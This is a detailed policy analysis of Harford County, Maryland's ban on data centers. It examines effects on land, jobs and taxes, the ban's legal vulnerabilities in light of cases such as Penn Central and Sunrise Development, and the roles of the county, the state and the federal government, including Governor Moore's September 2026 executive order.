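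Claims of large temperature spikes also depend on whether the measurements were of surfaces or air. Satellites record the temperature of roofs and pavement, which would be hotter than grass on a sunny day even with every server switched off. That is a real change to the land, but it isn't a measure of how warm the air would be in Cornell's yard. Thermometers upwind and downwind of a working data center would give a better estimate of that. Mountain Branch is a golf course, which starts out cooler than a parking lot, so a study of a site that was already paved might underestimate the change there.

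### Farmland

The land a data center needs varies widely. A proposal in Woodlawn, in Baltimore County, would put 150 megawatts on 42 acres (The BayNet), and the Landover plan would put 820 megawatts on about 90. A 100-megawatt data center would take 28 acres at the Woodlawn plan's density and 44 at the density of Natelli's plan in Calvert. Amazon's proposal in Calvert covered 2,000 acres.

Whether data centers take farmland depends on where a county allows them. Several of Maryland's big proposals would reuse developed land: a dead shopping mall in Landover, a former aluminum smelter in Frederick, an old coal plant in Dickerson and empty Social Security offices in Woodlawn. In January 2025, the state's association of counties asked legislators to have the data center impact study cover farmland and conserved land, according to Conduit Street's *MACo Supports Data Center Impact Analysis With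 Environmental Amendments* (2025).

Mountain Branch is a golf course, so building there would not itself have removed a working farm. The neighbors' worry about farmland is more about what might follow, such as new power lines across fields or a second campus next door. The enlargement of Frederick's data center zone gives that worry some support. Harford also spends heavily to preserve farmland. Cassilly's proposed fiscal 2027 budget included $12.8 million for it, according to Conduit Street's *Harford Exec Cassilly Proposes Record Funding for Schools, Public Safety* (2026).

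### House prices

Both sides can quote the same research on house prices. A 2025 George Mason University study of sales in northern Virginia found no evidence that being near a data center lowered a home's value, according to *What to know about data centers in Maryland* (Overs, 2026). The Maryland Tech Council's *Strong Economy. Strong Communities* (2026) puts it more strongly, stressing under the heading "Property Values Can Rise Near Data Centers" that homes closer to data centers sold for more on average.

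That average does not show that data centers raised home prices. Developers built them in northern Virginia near good roads, fiber cables and employers, and home buyers like some of those things too. A better test would track the prices of the same houses before and after a data center arrived and compare them with the prices of similar houses farther away. It would also separate homes where residents can see or hear the buildings from those a mile away.

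The finding is evidence against predictions that home prices will collapse across a whole town, but it is weak evidence about Joppa. Buyers in suburban Loudoun expect offices and traffic, while people who buy a house among farms are paying partly for the rural setting. Overs noted that it was too soon to tell what would happen in Maryland. Stable prices also would not have addressed Flatau's fear that her children would stop visiting.

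### Jobs

Building a data center takes many more people than running one. Maryland Tech Council's *Data Centers Can Accelerate Maryland's Job Growth and Bridge State's Budget Gap* estimates that a typical project of about 800,000 square feet would support 5,000 jobs during construction and nearly 500 afterward. The construction figure includes "indirect" jobs, such as those at suppliers, so fewer than 5,000 people would work on the site.

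A second model gives a better idea of what one county would get. Maryland Tech Council's *The Economic Impacts of Data Center Development in Prince George's County* (2025) assumes a site of the same floor area that draws 300 megawatts. The group's summary, *New Study*, puts the permanent jobs in the county at more than 250. At that ratio, a 100-megawatt site would provide about 83 jobs, or less than one for every thousand households in a county with about 100,000 households.

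These estimates come from the Tech Council, which wants data centers built, but its figure of 250 permanent jobs is not obviously inflated. JLARC found that a typical 250,000-square-foot building employed about 50 full-time workers, roughly half of them contractors, and that as many as 1,500 people worked on its construction at the peak. At the same ratio, 800,000 square feet would employ about 160 permanent workers on site, and suppliers and local spending could plausibly account for the other 90 jobs.

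The bigger problem is that the construction job figures don't show how many jobs a data center would add. The Prince George's model uses IMPLAN, software that traces spending from one industry to the next. Such models count the jobs a project supports without subtracting the work the same pipefitters would have found elsewhere. If contractors are already busy, a data center in Joppa may mostly draw workers from other projects. It would help Ryan Ambrose's union most in a slump, when other work is scarce.

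The Tech Council also points to Virginia, where it says data centers support nearly 80,000 jobs and produced more than $1 billion in state and local tax revenue as of 2022 (Streetcar Suburbs). JLARC similarly estimates 74,000 jobs, but it found that most of the benefit came from construction. Builders in Virginia can move from one project to the next because hundreds more data centers are planned or under way, while in a county with a single campus the construction work would end once the campus was built.

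Better Maryland data may be hard to get. In *Data Centers are said to create jobs, but people need to know*, the environmental group Nature Forward describes its difficulty getting job figures from the state. The group welcomed the impact study partly for that reason.

### How a county taxes a data center

Tax revenue is a stronger argument for a data center than jobs are, partly because a small workforce brings few new families who need schools and roads. "Data centers create tax base without creating a lot of demand for public services," the economist Anirban Basu told a panel in Baltimore (The Banner). Basu heads Sage Policy Group, which did the Prince George's modeling for the Tech Council. *Maryland Data Center Impact* (Mangum, Zorn and Arel, 2020), a report for the technology trade association NetChoice, made the same case for Prince George's and three other Maryland counties. Basu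 and NetChoice are interested parties, but the reasoning is sound as long as the county does not have to pay for roads, pipes or emergency services that the site needs.

Maryland counties tax real property, which is land and buildings, and business personal property, which is equipment. A data center's equipment is mainly servers. A county may tax equipment at up to two and a half times its real property rate. Wicomico County, for example, taxes real property at about 78 cents per $100 of value in fiscal 2027. Its personal property rate was just over $2 before a recent cut.

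Servers lose their value quickly, unlike buildings, which can hold theirs. Maryland's assessors reduce the value of computer equipment by 30% of its original cost each year, until it reaches 10% of that cost. A server that cost $10,000 is therefore assessed at $7,000 in the first year, $4,000 in the second and $1,000 from then on. A county's revenue from taxing this equipment depends on how often the operator buys new machines.

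The county's tax revenue would also depend on whether it offered data centers a tax break. Anne Arundel's former tax break was open to data centers that invested $10 million and created at least 10 jobs, WMAR-2 News reported. The servers in one room of a hyperscale data center could cost many times that $10 million minimum.

### What Howard and Loudoun collect

Howard County collected about $552,000 from data centers in the 2025 tax year, according to The Banner. Loudoun County, Virginia, expected roughly $900 million in fiscal 2025, about 1,600 times as much.

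Most of the gap comes from how many data centers each county has and what is inside them. Loudoun has about 200, after years of letting developers build without a public hearing. Howard has a handful, which Christiana Rigby describes as small, older facilities, and one belongs to a hospital system that may not owe property tax. If Howard has four, they pay an average of about $140,000 each, compared with about $4.5 million in Loudoun. Loudoun's buildings are larger and hold more new equipment, which the county taxes at $4.15 per $100, well above what a Maryland county like Harford charges.

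One hyperscale campus would have paid Harford far more than Howard's old cloud storage sites pay, but it would not have matched Loudoun's revenue, which took decades and hundreds of buildings to reach. So neither county's revenue is a good forecast for Harford's. Loudoun also depends so heavily on data centers that a fall in server purchases could cause a large budget shortfall.

### An estimate for Harford

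A rough calculation shows what a 100-megawatt site might pay Harford each year. It rests on these assumptions:

- **Land and buildings.** They are worth $600 million, or $6 million per megawatt. The Landover plan, at $5 billion for 820 megawatts, works out to about the same.
- **Tax rates.** Harford charges about 98 cents per $100 on real property and two and a half times that, $2.45, on equipment. Neighboring Cecil County proposed a similar real property rate, about 97 cents, for fiscal 2027 (Conduit Street's *Cecil Proposed Budget Cuts Tax Rates, Expands School Funding, Public Safety Investments* (2026)).
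- **Servers.** They cost $10 million per megawatt for ordinary cloud computing or $30 million for AI. The operator replaces a fifth of them each year, so on average the county can tax 28% of what they cost.
- **Budget.** The county's general fund, which pays for most services, is roughly $800 million a year.

The site is in full operation, outside any town, with no other tax breaks. The estimate leaves out income taxes and any power plant.

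| Equipment | Tax on land and buildings | Tax on equipment | Yearly total | Share of general fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| County exempts it | $5.9 million | $0 | $5.9 million | 0.7% |
| Cloud servers | $5.9 million | $6.9 million | $12.7 million | 1.6% |
| AI servers | $5.9 million | $20.6 million | $26.5 million | 3.3% |

The Tech Council's model is at the low end of this range. It predicts nearly $20 million a year for Prince George's County from 300 megawatts, or about $6.7 million per 100 megawatts. The BayNet described the modeled site as similar to the one proposed in Landover, but the Landover plan was for nearly three times the power and five times the floor area.

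The middle estimate, $12.7 million, is about what Cassilly proposed to spend on farmland preservation. It comes to around $127 a year for each Harford household, a little less than the roughly $144 a year that each may already be paying for data centers across the region. According to *FY2026 Budget Message from County Executive Bob Cassilly*, the state shifted $6.2 million in extra costs onto the county in one year. The lowest estimate would not have covered that amount.

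These sums are useful, but Anne Blocker was right that Harford can do without them. The county could also keep less than this, because Maryland gives less school aid to counties with more taxable wealth, and part of the gain would replace that lost aid. The state's own property tax, 11.2 cents per $100, would raise another $670,000 from the land and buildings, but that money pays the state's debts (Conduit Street's *State Keeps Property Tax Rate Flat for Fiscal 2027* (2026)).

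Revenue could also swing sharply. If the operator bought $1 billion of servers all at once, the tax on them would be about $17 million in the first year and less than $2.5 million by the third. A careful county would spend the early money on one-time projects, such as a school building, rather than on salaries.

The ban did not reduce Harford's current budget, because the county was not yet collecting this revenue. Anne Arundel County's budget office likewise found that its own proposed ban would have no immediate effect on revenue but could reduce future property tax. Harford loses future revenue only if a developer would have built there without the ban.

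### What strict standards could change

Water use is the easiest harm to limit. A county can require a sealed cooling loop, cap daily water use and meter it. It can also cut generator exhaust by requiring cleaner engines, restricting tests to certain hours and banning them on days with poor air quality. Siting rules can protect farmland. In Montgomery County, Marc Elrich's proposed limits included allowing data centers only in industrial zones and setting stricter noise and pollution rules for generators.

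Some of these rules can conflict. Elrich also wanted data centers to supply at least 80% of their own energy. Unless that energy came from clean sources or from elsewhere, the rule would protect other people's bills by putting a power plant next to the data center's neighbors. Cooling without evaporation saves water but can require more fans, which add noise.

Noise limits can make a data center much quieter at the property line, particularly if the county measures at night and counts low-frequency hum, but they cannot make it silent. Standards can do little about the years of construction or the heat, since nearly all the electricity the building uses becomes heat that has to be released outside. Trees and earth banks can screen large buildings, but the land behind them is still an industrial site.

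A wide buffer reduces nearly all of these effects, so distance is the most valuable standard for people living nearby. At Mountain Branch, a developer would have had to fit the buildings, cooling equipment and a power plant on the part of the golf course outside the buffer.

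## Whether the ban would survive in court, and where it applies

Jimmy Paquette, the Havre de Grace resident who wanted limits on data centers but disliked the bill's wording, told the council on June 9 that a developer would sue and a judge would ask Harford to define a data center. "And this bill will not have an answer, and that is a vulnerability," he said, according to CBS News. The council passed the bill that night without adding a definition.

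The omission matters much more for small buildings than for the campus proposed at Mountain Branch, which is a data center by any definition.

### A telephone building as a test case

Verizon's site on Carsins Run Road, which once belonged to the telephone company MCI, handles long-distance calls. According to Paquette, it has about 114,000 square feet of buildings on 34.5 acres and draws at least 1.8 megawatts. It is full of computers that process other people's data, so it is probably a data center in the everyday sense. Verizon could argue that it is a switching station because it only passes data along, rather than storing and processing it as a data center does.

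Other Maryland laws support both readings, and Harford planners have no local rule for choosing between them. The Howard County Council's pause covers any "data processing and telecommunications center", which plainly includes a telephone site. Montgomery County's current ban applies only above 25 megawatts.

The ban probably doesn't apply to a server room inside a hospital or school, because zoning officials normally treat it as part of the hospital or school. It is less clear whether the ban applies to separate buildings, such as a new telephone switching station or a cable company's local hub.

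The definition of a "data processing center" that Paquette found in a 2022 zoning decision, Case No. 5970, may cause the county a different problem. Zoning codes usually define a term because another provision uses it. If Harford's code listed data processing centers as a permitted use in any district, Cassilly was wrong to say that it didn't allow data centers anywhere, and the ban took away a right that some landowners had. The use charts in Harford County's *Zoning Code* (2025), the edition published before the ban, should show whether the code listed them.

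Whatever the term means, Verizon can probably keep running its site as a nonconforming use. Paquette reports that the county approved the site through special exceptions in 1983, 1986 and 1987, and that it became nonconforming after the 2008 zoning code. The ban is also in the zoning certificate part of the county code, which does not require a certificate for a lawful use that predates the rules.

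That protection covers the existing use. Maryland courts generally allow a nonconforming use to become busier, but not to change into a different use. Verizon could handle more calls with newer equipment, but if it replaced its switches with AI servers, the county could argue that this is a new use. It would also be harder to predict whether the examiner would approve another expansion like the one in 2022, since the code may now ban the use by name.

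### Paquette's replacement wording

Paquette's proposed exemption would apply to telecommunications sites of up to 5 megawatts that use only air cooling. A new site would need at least 100 acres. Its buildings could cover 3% of the land, up to 125,000 square feet, and a permanent conservation easement would protect the rest.

His brief is unreliable about the site on which he bases these limits. It lists a 3,000-ton chilled-water plant there in one place and air units that use no water in another. A plant that size can remove more than 10 megawatts of heat, which is a lot for a building said to draw less than 5, though some of the capacity may be spare. The brief also reports no community complaints, yet describes a neighbor's objections at the 2022 hearing to generator noise, light and runoff. All the details of Case No. 5970 given here come from his account, so the county should check the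 decision itself before relying on them.

A bigger flaw is that the proposed definition treats "any facility, structure, or operation" as a prohibited data center if it meets one of six tests, which include drawing more than 5 megawatts on average, using any kind of water-based cooling, and running an AI model. Paquette set out to narrow the ban, but read literally, this wording would extend it to large factories, office blocks with cooling towers, and doctors' offices that use AI to read scans on their own computers.

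One of his technical limits is also more likely to exclude a telephone building than an AI campus. He would require a power usage effectiveness of 1.4 or less, meaning that a site could use at most 40% more electricity than its computers do. He says that any hyperscale AI facility would fail, but big operators often report figures near 1.1, and older and smaller sites tend to do worse.

The county could fix most of this by defining a data center as a building whose main purpose is to house computers that store or process data for others, and then applying a megawatt limit to the whole site. The 5-megawatt limit would work well enough for that.

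### Lawsuits so far

Nobody appears to have sued Harford County over the ban as of early December 2026. After the vote, the Maryland Tech Council said the ban raised constitutional questions and opened the county to lawsuits, according to WMAR-2 News' *No brainer Harford County Council unanimously votes to ban data centers*, but the group has not announced a lawsuit. The most likely plaintiff is Bill Vasilakopoulos.

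If a court struck down the ban, Harford would return to its old zoning code, which the county reads as not allowing data centers either. A developer would still have to show that the old code allowed the project, or persuade the council to change the code.

He could also challenge the council's claim that there was an emergency, but that claim mainly affected when the ban took effect. The bill got enough votes to pass as an ordinary law, which would have taken effect in August. Winning this argument now would change little unless a court threw out the whole bill because the emergency claim was wrong.

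Developers elsewhere have sued, and the largest claim is against Monroe Township in southern New Jersey. Hexa Builders bought about 170 acres there in 2022 for $5 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A South Jersey town banned data centers* (2026). In 2025 the township changed its plan for the site to allow data centers. In early 2026 it drafted standards for them, dropped the draft, and adopted a ban on April 22. Two weeks before the ban, Hexa had applied to turn an approved warehouse into a data center.

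Hexa sued Monroe Township on June 5 for more than $300 million, 60 times what the land cost. The township moved the case to federal court and, in late July, asked the court to dismiss it. Hexa wanted the case returned to state court, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Monroe Township has requested the dismissal of a $300 million lawsuit* (2026).

On May 27, a developer sued Hill County, Texas, over its one-year moratorium on data centers. The developer had spent 16 months and more than $1 million to obtain about 800 acres, and said the county could owe more than $100 million, according to Lakelander's *Developer sues over data center moratorium* (2026). The county repealed the moratorium a week later and the case ended without a ruling, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums*.

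The strongest argument against a county moratorium in Texas is that counties there have no power to impose one, according to the law firm K&L Gates' analysis *Machines Fight Back* (2026). That argument would probably fail in Maryland, where counties have home-rule authority, as Venable noted, and state law expressly lets charter counties like Harford pass zoning laws.

Several other cases were pending when last reported:

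- **Andover Township, New Jersey.** National Land Developers sued on July 10. It says the township introduced operating standards for data centers and replaced them with a ban days later.
- **Chatham County, North Carolina.** A developer says a 12-month moratorium blocks a 750-megawatt project on land zoned for heavy industry, after an $11 million investment, according to North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026).
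- **Urbana, Ohio.** Thor Equities went to federal court after the city passed an emergency moratorium and voted to repeal the zoning that had allowed its project, Peak of Ohio's *Thor Equities files federal lawsuit against Urbana over data center project* reported.
- **Hawkins County, Tennessee.** A cryptocurrency company is challenging a countywide ban.

Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process* describes similar federal suits across the country. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether any of these bans or pauses is constitutional, so Harford's lawyers have to argue mostly from older zoning cases.

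### Vagueness

Paquette's first argument is that the ban is too vague. A law violates the constitutional right to due process if ordinary people cannot tell what it prohibits, or if it lets officials enforce it however they like. But the US Supreme Court applies this rule less strictly to business regulations than to laws that restrict speech. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), it also held that someone whose conduct a law clearly covers cannot challenge it for being vague as applied to others.

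That is the county's best answer to Vasilakopoulos, and it looks strong because laws often leave common words undefined, and courts then use their ordinary meaning.

A telephone company refused a permit for a small switching station would have a better case against the ban than a developer of large data centers. But a judge would probably read the ban narrowly enough to exclude the station rather than strike it down. Maryland's highest court held in *Aspen Hill Venture v. Montgomery County Council* (1972) that courts should not extend zoning restrictions to cases they don't clearly cover. The county would then lose the case but keep its ban on large data centers.

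### Excluding a lawful use everywhere

Harford's ban keeps data centers out of every zoning district. In Pennsylvania, which borders the county to the north, a township has to justify a ban this broad. In *Exton Quarries v. Zoning Board of Adjustment* (1967), the state's highest court struck down a total ban on quarries and said that excluding a business completely requires a stronger reason than confining it to one area.

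Maryland does not appear to have a similar rule. A challenger would have to show that the ban has no reasonable connection to public health, safety or welfare, or that it treats data centers differently from similar uses for no good reason. Harford can point to power demand, noise and the loss of open land, and under the federal test it does not need to prove these harms. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the US Supreme Court said that a law can rest on rational speculation without evidence.

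The county's unpublished research therefore matters less in court than it did at the hearings. Hexa's lawyer, Jim Maley, complained that in Monroe "nobody is giving any testimonial, any scientific reasons" for the ban, but that complaint alone is unlikely to win a federal case. In Tennessee, the Beacon Center makes a similar argument for the cryptocurrency company in *ExoticRidge v. Hawkins County*. It also says Hawkins County skipped the notice and public comment that zoning laws require. Harford held a public hearing on its ban, so the second argument would not help a challenger there much.

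Maryland judges sometimes reject a zoning law as irrational. In *Kirsch v. Prince George's County* (1993), the state's highest court struck down an ordinance that restricted houses rented to students but not identical houses rented to other people. A developer could make the same argument by comparing data centers to warehouses, which are also large and noisy and which Harford allows up to a size limit. The county could reply that no warehouse uses 100 megawatts. That would help defend a ban on hyperscale campuses but not on small server buildings, which is another reason to put a threshold in the law.

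The politics of the ban could slightly weaken the county's case in court. *New Jersey Data Center Bans Draw a Second Developer Lawsuit*, a lawyer's alert (McKillop, 2026), finds the same weakness in Monroe and Andover, which both developed reasonable standards and then abandoned them for a ban after public opposition. Harford dropped a pause meant to produce standards, but it had not drafted any.

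### Vested rights

In Maryland, an owner can finish a project under the old rules after the law changes only if the owner has a valid permit and has started construction that people can see and recognize. The state's highest court explained this in *Prince George's County v. Sunrise Development* (1993). Buying land, hiring engineers or filing an application is not enough.

Vasilakopoulos does not appear to have filed an application, so this claim looks very weak. His complaint that officials knew about his plan long before the ban does not change that, because knowing about a project is different from approving it and Maryland courts rarely hold a local government to informal assurances.

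Developers who already hold permits have stronger grounds to sue. Bloomberg Law's *County Move to Bar ICE Detention Site Prompts Developer to Sue* (2026) reported that a developer sued nearby Howard County in federal court in March after the county revoked a permit for an immigration detention center. Monroe tried to prevent such claims by stating in its ban that no earlier approval gives anyone a right to a data center. Harford had no approved projects that could lead to such claims.

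### Taking property without compensation

The Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property, and a regulation can amount to a taking. If a rule destroys all economic use of the land, the owner normally gets compensation (*Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council*, 1992). Otherwise a court weighs how much value the owner lost, whether the rule upset reasonable expectations the owner relied on when investing, and what kind of action the government took (*Penn Central v. New York City*, 1978).

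Mountain Branch can still operate as a golf course, so Vasilakopoulos could not show a total loss. He may have lost the chance of a very profitable sale, but courts do not guarantee landowners the most profitable use of their land. He also had little basis for expecting such a sale if the old code did not allow data centers. His claim would be stronger if the use charts turned out to allow data processing centers on his land.

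Harford has reason to take such claims seriously, because in 2018 a Harford jury awarded a company more than $45 million over a zoning change. The company, Maryland Reclamation Associates, had bought land near Havre de Grace in 1990 for a rubble landfill, after the county included the project in its solid waste plan. A new council then tightened the zoning rules with an emergency bill. The county did not have to pay the award because the state's highest court ruled in 2020 that the company had missed a three-year deadline to sue. Unlike Vasilakopoulos, the company had county support before it bought its land. If the same deadline runs from the day the data center ban took effect, a claim against the ban could come as late as June 2029.

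### Free speech

Hexa argues that data centers are "a medium of expression" and that banning them burdens the speech of everyone who communicates through them. Paquette warns that Harford could face a similar claim, and cites *City of Los Angeles v. Preferred Communications* (1986), in which Los Angeles had refused a cable company access to utility poles. The Supreme Court agreed that the company's business involved speech, but sent the case back without deciding whether the city had violated the First Amendment.

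A better precedent for developers is *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on paper and ink. A government cannot avoid the First Amendment just by regulating the tools of publishing, and a developer could argue that servers are such tools.

Monroe argues that its ban controls whether someone may build a physical facility and has nothing to do with any speaker or message. Harford could argue the same. Its residents can still use chatbots and social media because the servers are elsewhere. The ban applies equally to servers that store hospital bills and those that store newspapers, and the county's reasons for it concern electricity and land. The developers' free-speech argument looks weak, though it is new enough that a court could rule unexpectedly.

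Paquette's wording might make it easier for a developer to argue that the county had singled out one kind of communication, because a ban on running AI models depends on what the computers produce. A limit in megawatts would apply whatever the computers were doing.

### Federal telecommunications law

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 bars local laws that prohibit, or effectively prohibit, a company from providing telecommunications service. To decide whether a law has that effect, the Federal Communications Commission asks whether it "materially inhibits" the service. Separate provisions protect cell towers.

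The act would give an AI campus little help because it protects services that carry customers' messages, such as telephone calls, while cloud computing and AI generally count as information services. Verizon or another telephone company could make a serious claim if Harford refused to allow a switching station the company needed to serve customers. The county's best answer would be that its ban does not cover telephone equipment, and the council could make this clear by stating it in the law.

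Paquette's exemption might not be enough, because few companies could find 100 acres for a small telephone building and set aside almost all of the land for conservation. The existing site on Carsins Run Road would be too small to qualify.

### Aberdeen, Bel Air and Havre de Grace

The ban covers "all zoning districts" in the county's own zoning. County zoning generally does not apply inside Maryland towns that run their own, as Harford's three incorporated towns, Aberdeen, Bel Air and Havre de Grace, do. *Harford County Unincorporated City Zoning Code*, a commercial index by Zoneomics, labels the county's code as covering the unincorporated area. *Town of Bel Air, Maryland, et al. v. Barton Bodt, et al* (Booth, 2024), a Maryland Supreme Court opinion about a zoning ordinance that Bel Air passed, shows that the town has its own zoning power.

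The ban probably does not apply in the county's three towns, including Bel Air, where the County Council voted for it, and Havre de Grace, where Paquette lives. Each town's code determines whether a developer could build a data center there. None appears to have announced its own ban.

Mountain Branch is outside all three towns, so the ban applies there. A landowner next to a town could ask the town to annex the land, but for five years after an annexation, Maryland law requires the town to get the county's consent before allowing a use substantially different from what county zoning permitted. Joppa does not border any of the three towns, so annexation is not a realistic option for Vasilakopoulos.

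People who live just outside a town could still end up beside a data center that the county cannot refuse. When a county zoning case involves land within a mile of a town, Harford County notifies the town of the hearing. If towns did the same for the county, it would at least have a warning.

### Aberdeen Proving Ground

The county also cannot enforce the ban at Aberdeen Proving Ground, a large Army base on the Chesapeake Bay. Under the Constitution, local governments cannot regulate the federal government unless Congress lets them. The Army operates supercomputers at the base, which suggests that the data center on Carsins Run Road is not the only one in the county, although Paquette believed it was.

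It is less clear whether the ban applies to private companies that work for the government. In an article about an immigration detention bill, ArcaMax reported that legal experts think local governments can usually regulate private landlords, developers and contractors. On that view, a defense contractor that wanted a data center in an office park outside the base would have to obey the ban.

Whether the ban applies at Aberdeen Proving Ground, the Army base in the county, could depend on the lease and on how much legal authority Maryland gave up when the Army acquired the land. The question is practical because a private developer already runs an office park on land leased from the Army there. If the Army invited a company to build a data center for the Army's own needs, the county would have little chance of stopping it. The county could more easily challenge a commercial AI campus on Army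 land, but the Army could argue that the lease served a federal purpose.

### The Frederick referendum ruling

Opponents of Frederick County's enlarged data center zone submitted 24,053 signatures for a referendum, and the county's election director accepted 21,029 of them, more than the 15,611 needed. Seven companies and four voters challenged the petition. In June, the Circuit Court for Frederick County ruled for the challengers in *Petition of Quantum Maryland, LLC, et al* (2026).

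The dispute was over what counts as a "law" in Frederick's charter, which lets voters petition against laws. The judge found the word ambiguous and turned to a December 2011 recording of the board that drafted the charter. Its members had discussed keeping zoning decisions off the ballot, but chose not to write that exception into the charter because they did not want people to think that anything about land use was changing. The judge concluded that voters could not petition the zoning ordinance to a referendum. He also found that the petition lacked the full text of the ordinance, which the charter requires.

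The Supreme Court of Maryland upheld that judgment in *In the Matter of Frederick County Data Center Referendum Committee* (2026) on June 30, the same day it heard the case. The court said it would explain its reasons later, but no opinion appears to have been published yet. Gibson (2026) reported in *Frederick County Pauses New Data Center Development* that County Executive Jessica Fitzwater then restarted talks on a community benefits agreement for the Quantum Frederick campus. The campus had already brought in more than $50 million in taxes on recording property documents.

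The main part of the ruling does not apply to Harford because, under the county charter published on eCode360, zoning regulations and comprehensive zoning maps are laws that "may be petitioned to referendum". The other part could matter because it concerns how residents write a petition. Bel Air's residents lost their case for a similar reason. According to Justia's *Maryland Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*, they collected 1,051 signatures on a document that did not ask for a referendum or give the ordinance's number, and adding a cover page afterward did not fix the problem.

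The ban itself can no longer be put to a referendum. The 60 days for filing a petition ended in August, and nobody appears to have filed one. But if a future council repealed the ban or wrote rules to allow data centers, opponents could try to put that law on the ballot. They would need signatures from 5% of the county's voters, or roughly 10,000 people. Far fewer people signed the online petition, and some of those signers may not vote in Harford.

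Opponents of data centers would have to seek a referendum when the council changed the law, because the charter does not allow referendums on decisions about individual sites. Once data centers were legal somewhere in the county, a neighbor could challenge the approval of a particular one only by appealing to the courts.

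## Whether the county, the state or Washington should decide

Maryland's legislature or Congress could undo Harford's ban much faster than a lawsuit could. Either could also protect it.

People disagree about which level of government should decide partly because a data center's noise is local while its effect on electricity prices is regional, and the region served by the grid operator PJM has no legislature of its own. Bryan Cornell and Krissy Flatau have the best claim to a say over what is built next to their homes, but a household in Baltimore has as much at stake in the power supply as they do.

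### Who wants which government to decide

The neighbors' group wants Harford to keep its right to refuse data centers. It also wants a statewide ban, which would stop counties that want the tax revenue from choosing to allow data centers.

In *Maryland Under Pressure as Local Moratoriums Supercharge Opposition to Data Centers*, Azhar (2026) reported in September that environmental groups were asking the state to slow the industry's growth and write statewide rules. A county that blocks a project can push it into a neighboring county, and pollution in one county's streams flows through others on its way to the Chesapeake Bay.

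The industry wants rules that developers can plan around, and its view of local control depends on what the local government decides. In its *End of Session Data Center Policy Review* (2026), the Data Center Alliance of Maryland objected to a bill setting statewide limits on noise, vibration and air emissions, partly because it would have "undercut local control". Two months later, the Maryland Tech Council, which publishes that review on its website, criticized Harford for banning data centers.

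County governments want the final say and more money. *Pennsylvania Data Center Order Puts Local Approval First* (Maryland Association of Counties, Conduit Street, 2026) points out that state law does not make developers cover the infrastructure and service costs they create for host counties.

### How the state could override the ban

Maryland counties get their zoning power from the state, and a state law that applies everywhere overrides a conflicting county law. For example, the legislature could override Harford's ban by requiring every county to allow data centers in industrial zones.

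Residents have reason to worry that the state could override the county, because it has recently done so with solar farms. In *Washington County v. Perennial Solar* (2019), Maryland's highest court held that a county could not use zoning to block a large solar farm, because the legislature had given that decision to the Public Service Commission. In 2025 the legislature set statewide siting standards for large solar projects and limited counties' power to prohibit them.

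The solar ruling could also affect a data center with its own power plant. A plant large enough to run a 100-megawatt campus would normally need the commission's approval, and the commission must consider the county's opinion but does not have to follow it. It could approve a power plant at Mountain Branch that the county opposed. But it could not overrule the county on the data center itself, and Bill Vasilakopoulos would have little use for the plant without the data center.

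A state can also protect local bans. In March 2026, South Dakota passed a law preserving local governments' authority to regulate, limit or prohibit data centers, according to *Data Center Legislation* (2026), a survey by the law firm McGuireWoods. Harford's residents asked the county council in May for protection from a state override. A similar law in Maryland would give them most of that protection, although a later legislature could repeal it.

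### The bills that failed in 2026

Maryland legislators introduced nearly 30 bills aimed at data centers in the 2026 session. According to the Data Center Alliance of Maryland, only one bill directly concerning data centers passed, the Utility RELIEF Act.

House Bill 120, sponsored by Delegate Mark Fisher, would have stopped new data center construction statewide until the legislature passed a law on building power plants alongside the data centers. It had a hearing on February 3 and never left committee. If it had passed, Harford would not have needed its own moratorium that spring.

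The legislature also rejected two bills that would have made developers disclose more, but the Utility RELIEF Act requires the Public Service Commission to set up a registry by July 1, 2027. Developers will report their energy needs, water sources, backup generators and control of the site. The commission will keep each report confidential and publish only combined figures, once a year.

The failed *House Bill 1411* would have been more useful to a county. It would have required owners of large planned data centers to send a disclosure report to state agencies and to the local officials responsible for planning, permits and the environment. It would also have required every county and town to adopt land use rules specifically for data centers, and Harford might have argued that a one-sentence ban was such a rule. The Data Center Alliance said the reports would have exposed information that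 developers need to keep from competitors.

Senate Bill 853 would have barred state and local officials from signing nondisclosure agreements with developers. Two other bills, listed in the Maryland General Assembly's *Data Centers* index, would have let counties set a special tax rate for data center equipment. A county like Harford would then have had another option besides refusing data centers or taxing them like any other business.

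### Moore's change of course

Governor Wes Moore initially supported the data center industry. He signed the 2024 law that loosened the rules for backup generators and vetoed the state's impact study. Willis and Wintrode (2026), in *Moore wanted to ‘supercharge’ Maryland data centers. Now he’s changing course*, describe him as trying to balance labor's support for data centers against calls for regulation from environmentalists and community groups.

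By April 2026, Governor Wes Moore was saying that data centers were "done dictating what rules they will follow", according to Maryland Reporter's *Battles over data centers intensify in the Maryland State House and communities* (2026). But in July, while he was running for re-election, Food & Water Watch accused him in *Governor Wes Moore's 6 Worst Moves on Climate* (2026) of failing on climate, "especially on data centers". In August, he told a conference of county officials that local governments should have the final say on whether a project goes ahead.

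### The executive order of September 23

Moore turned that position into an executive order on September 23, 2026. It covers data centers that expect to use at least 25 megawatts at their peak, a quarter of what a typical hyperscale site draws. A task force of seven state agencies will review projects that seek state permits, incentives or other support. Gibson (2026), in *Moore Signs Executive Order Setting New Rules for Maryland Data Centers*, lists the five areas it will examine:

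- protection of electricity customers and the grid
- economic benefits
- community input
- environmental protection
- transparency

The task force will publish one of three ratings for each project: aligned with the state's principles, conditionally aligned, or not aligned. The Express' *New data centers in neighboring Maryland to get additional scrutiny* (2026) reports that a project rated "not aligned" cannot get a state grant, loan or incentive. State agencies must also put off detailed review of its permit applications until the developer documents all the local land use approvals it needs.

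Moore said at the signing that "the state will not go around a local community's 'no'". The order neither limits Harford's ban nor gives it new legal force. Even with a good rating from the task force, a developer in Joppa would still need the county's permission, which the ban rules out. A bad rating would add a practical obstacle, because state agencies would wait for local approvals that the developer could not get.

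The promise is weaker than it sounds because it rests on an executive order, which directs state agencies but does not change the law. Governor Wes Moore's office described the order as "codifying" a framework, but Moore or a later governor could withdraw it. Moore also might not be able to stop the legislature from overriding county bans, since legislators have already overturned his veto of the impact study.

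Pennsylvania, just north of Harford, ties state permits to local consent more firmly. Under an order that Governor Josh Shapiro signed in August, no data center gets a state permit until it has every local approval, even if it meets all the state's standards. McGuireWoods concluded that this effectively gives local communities a veto.

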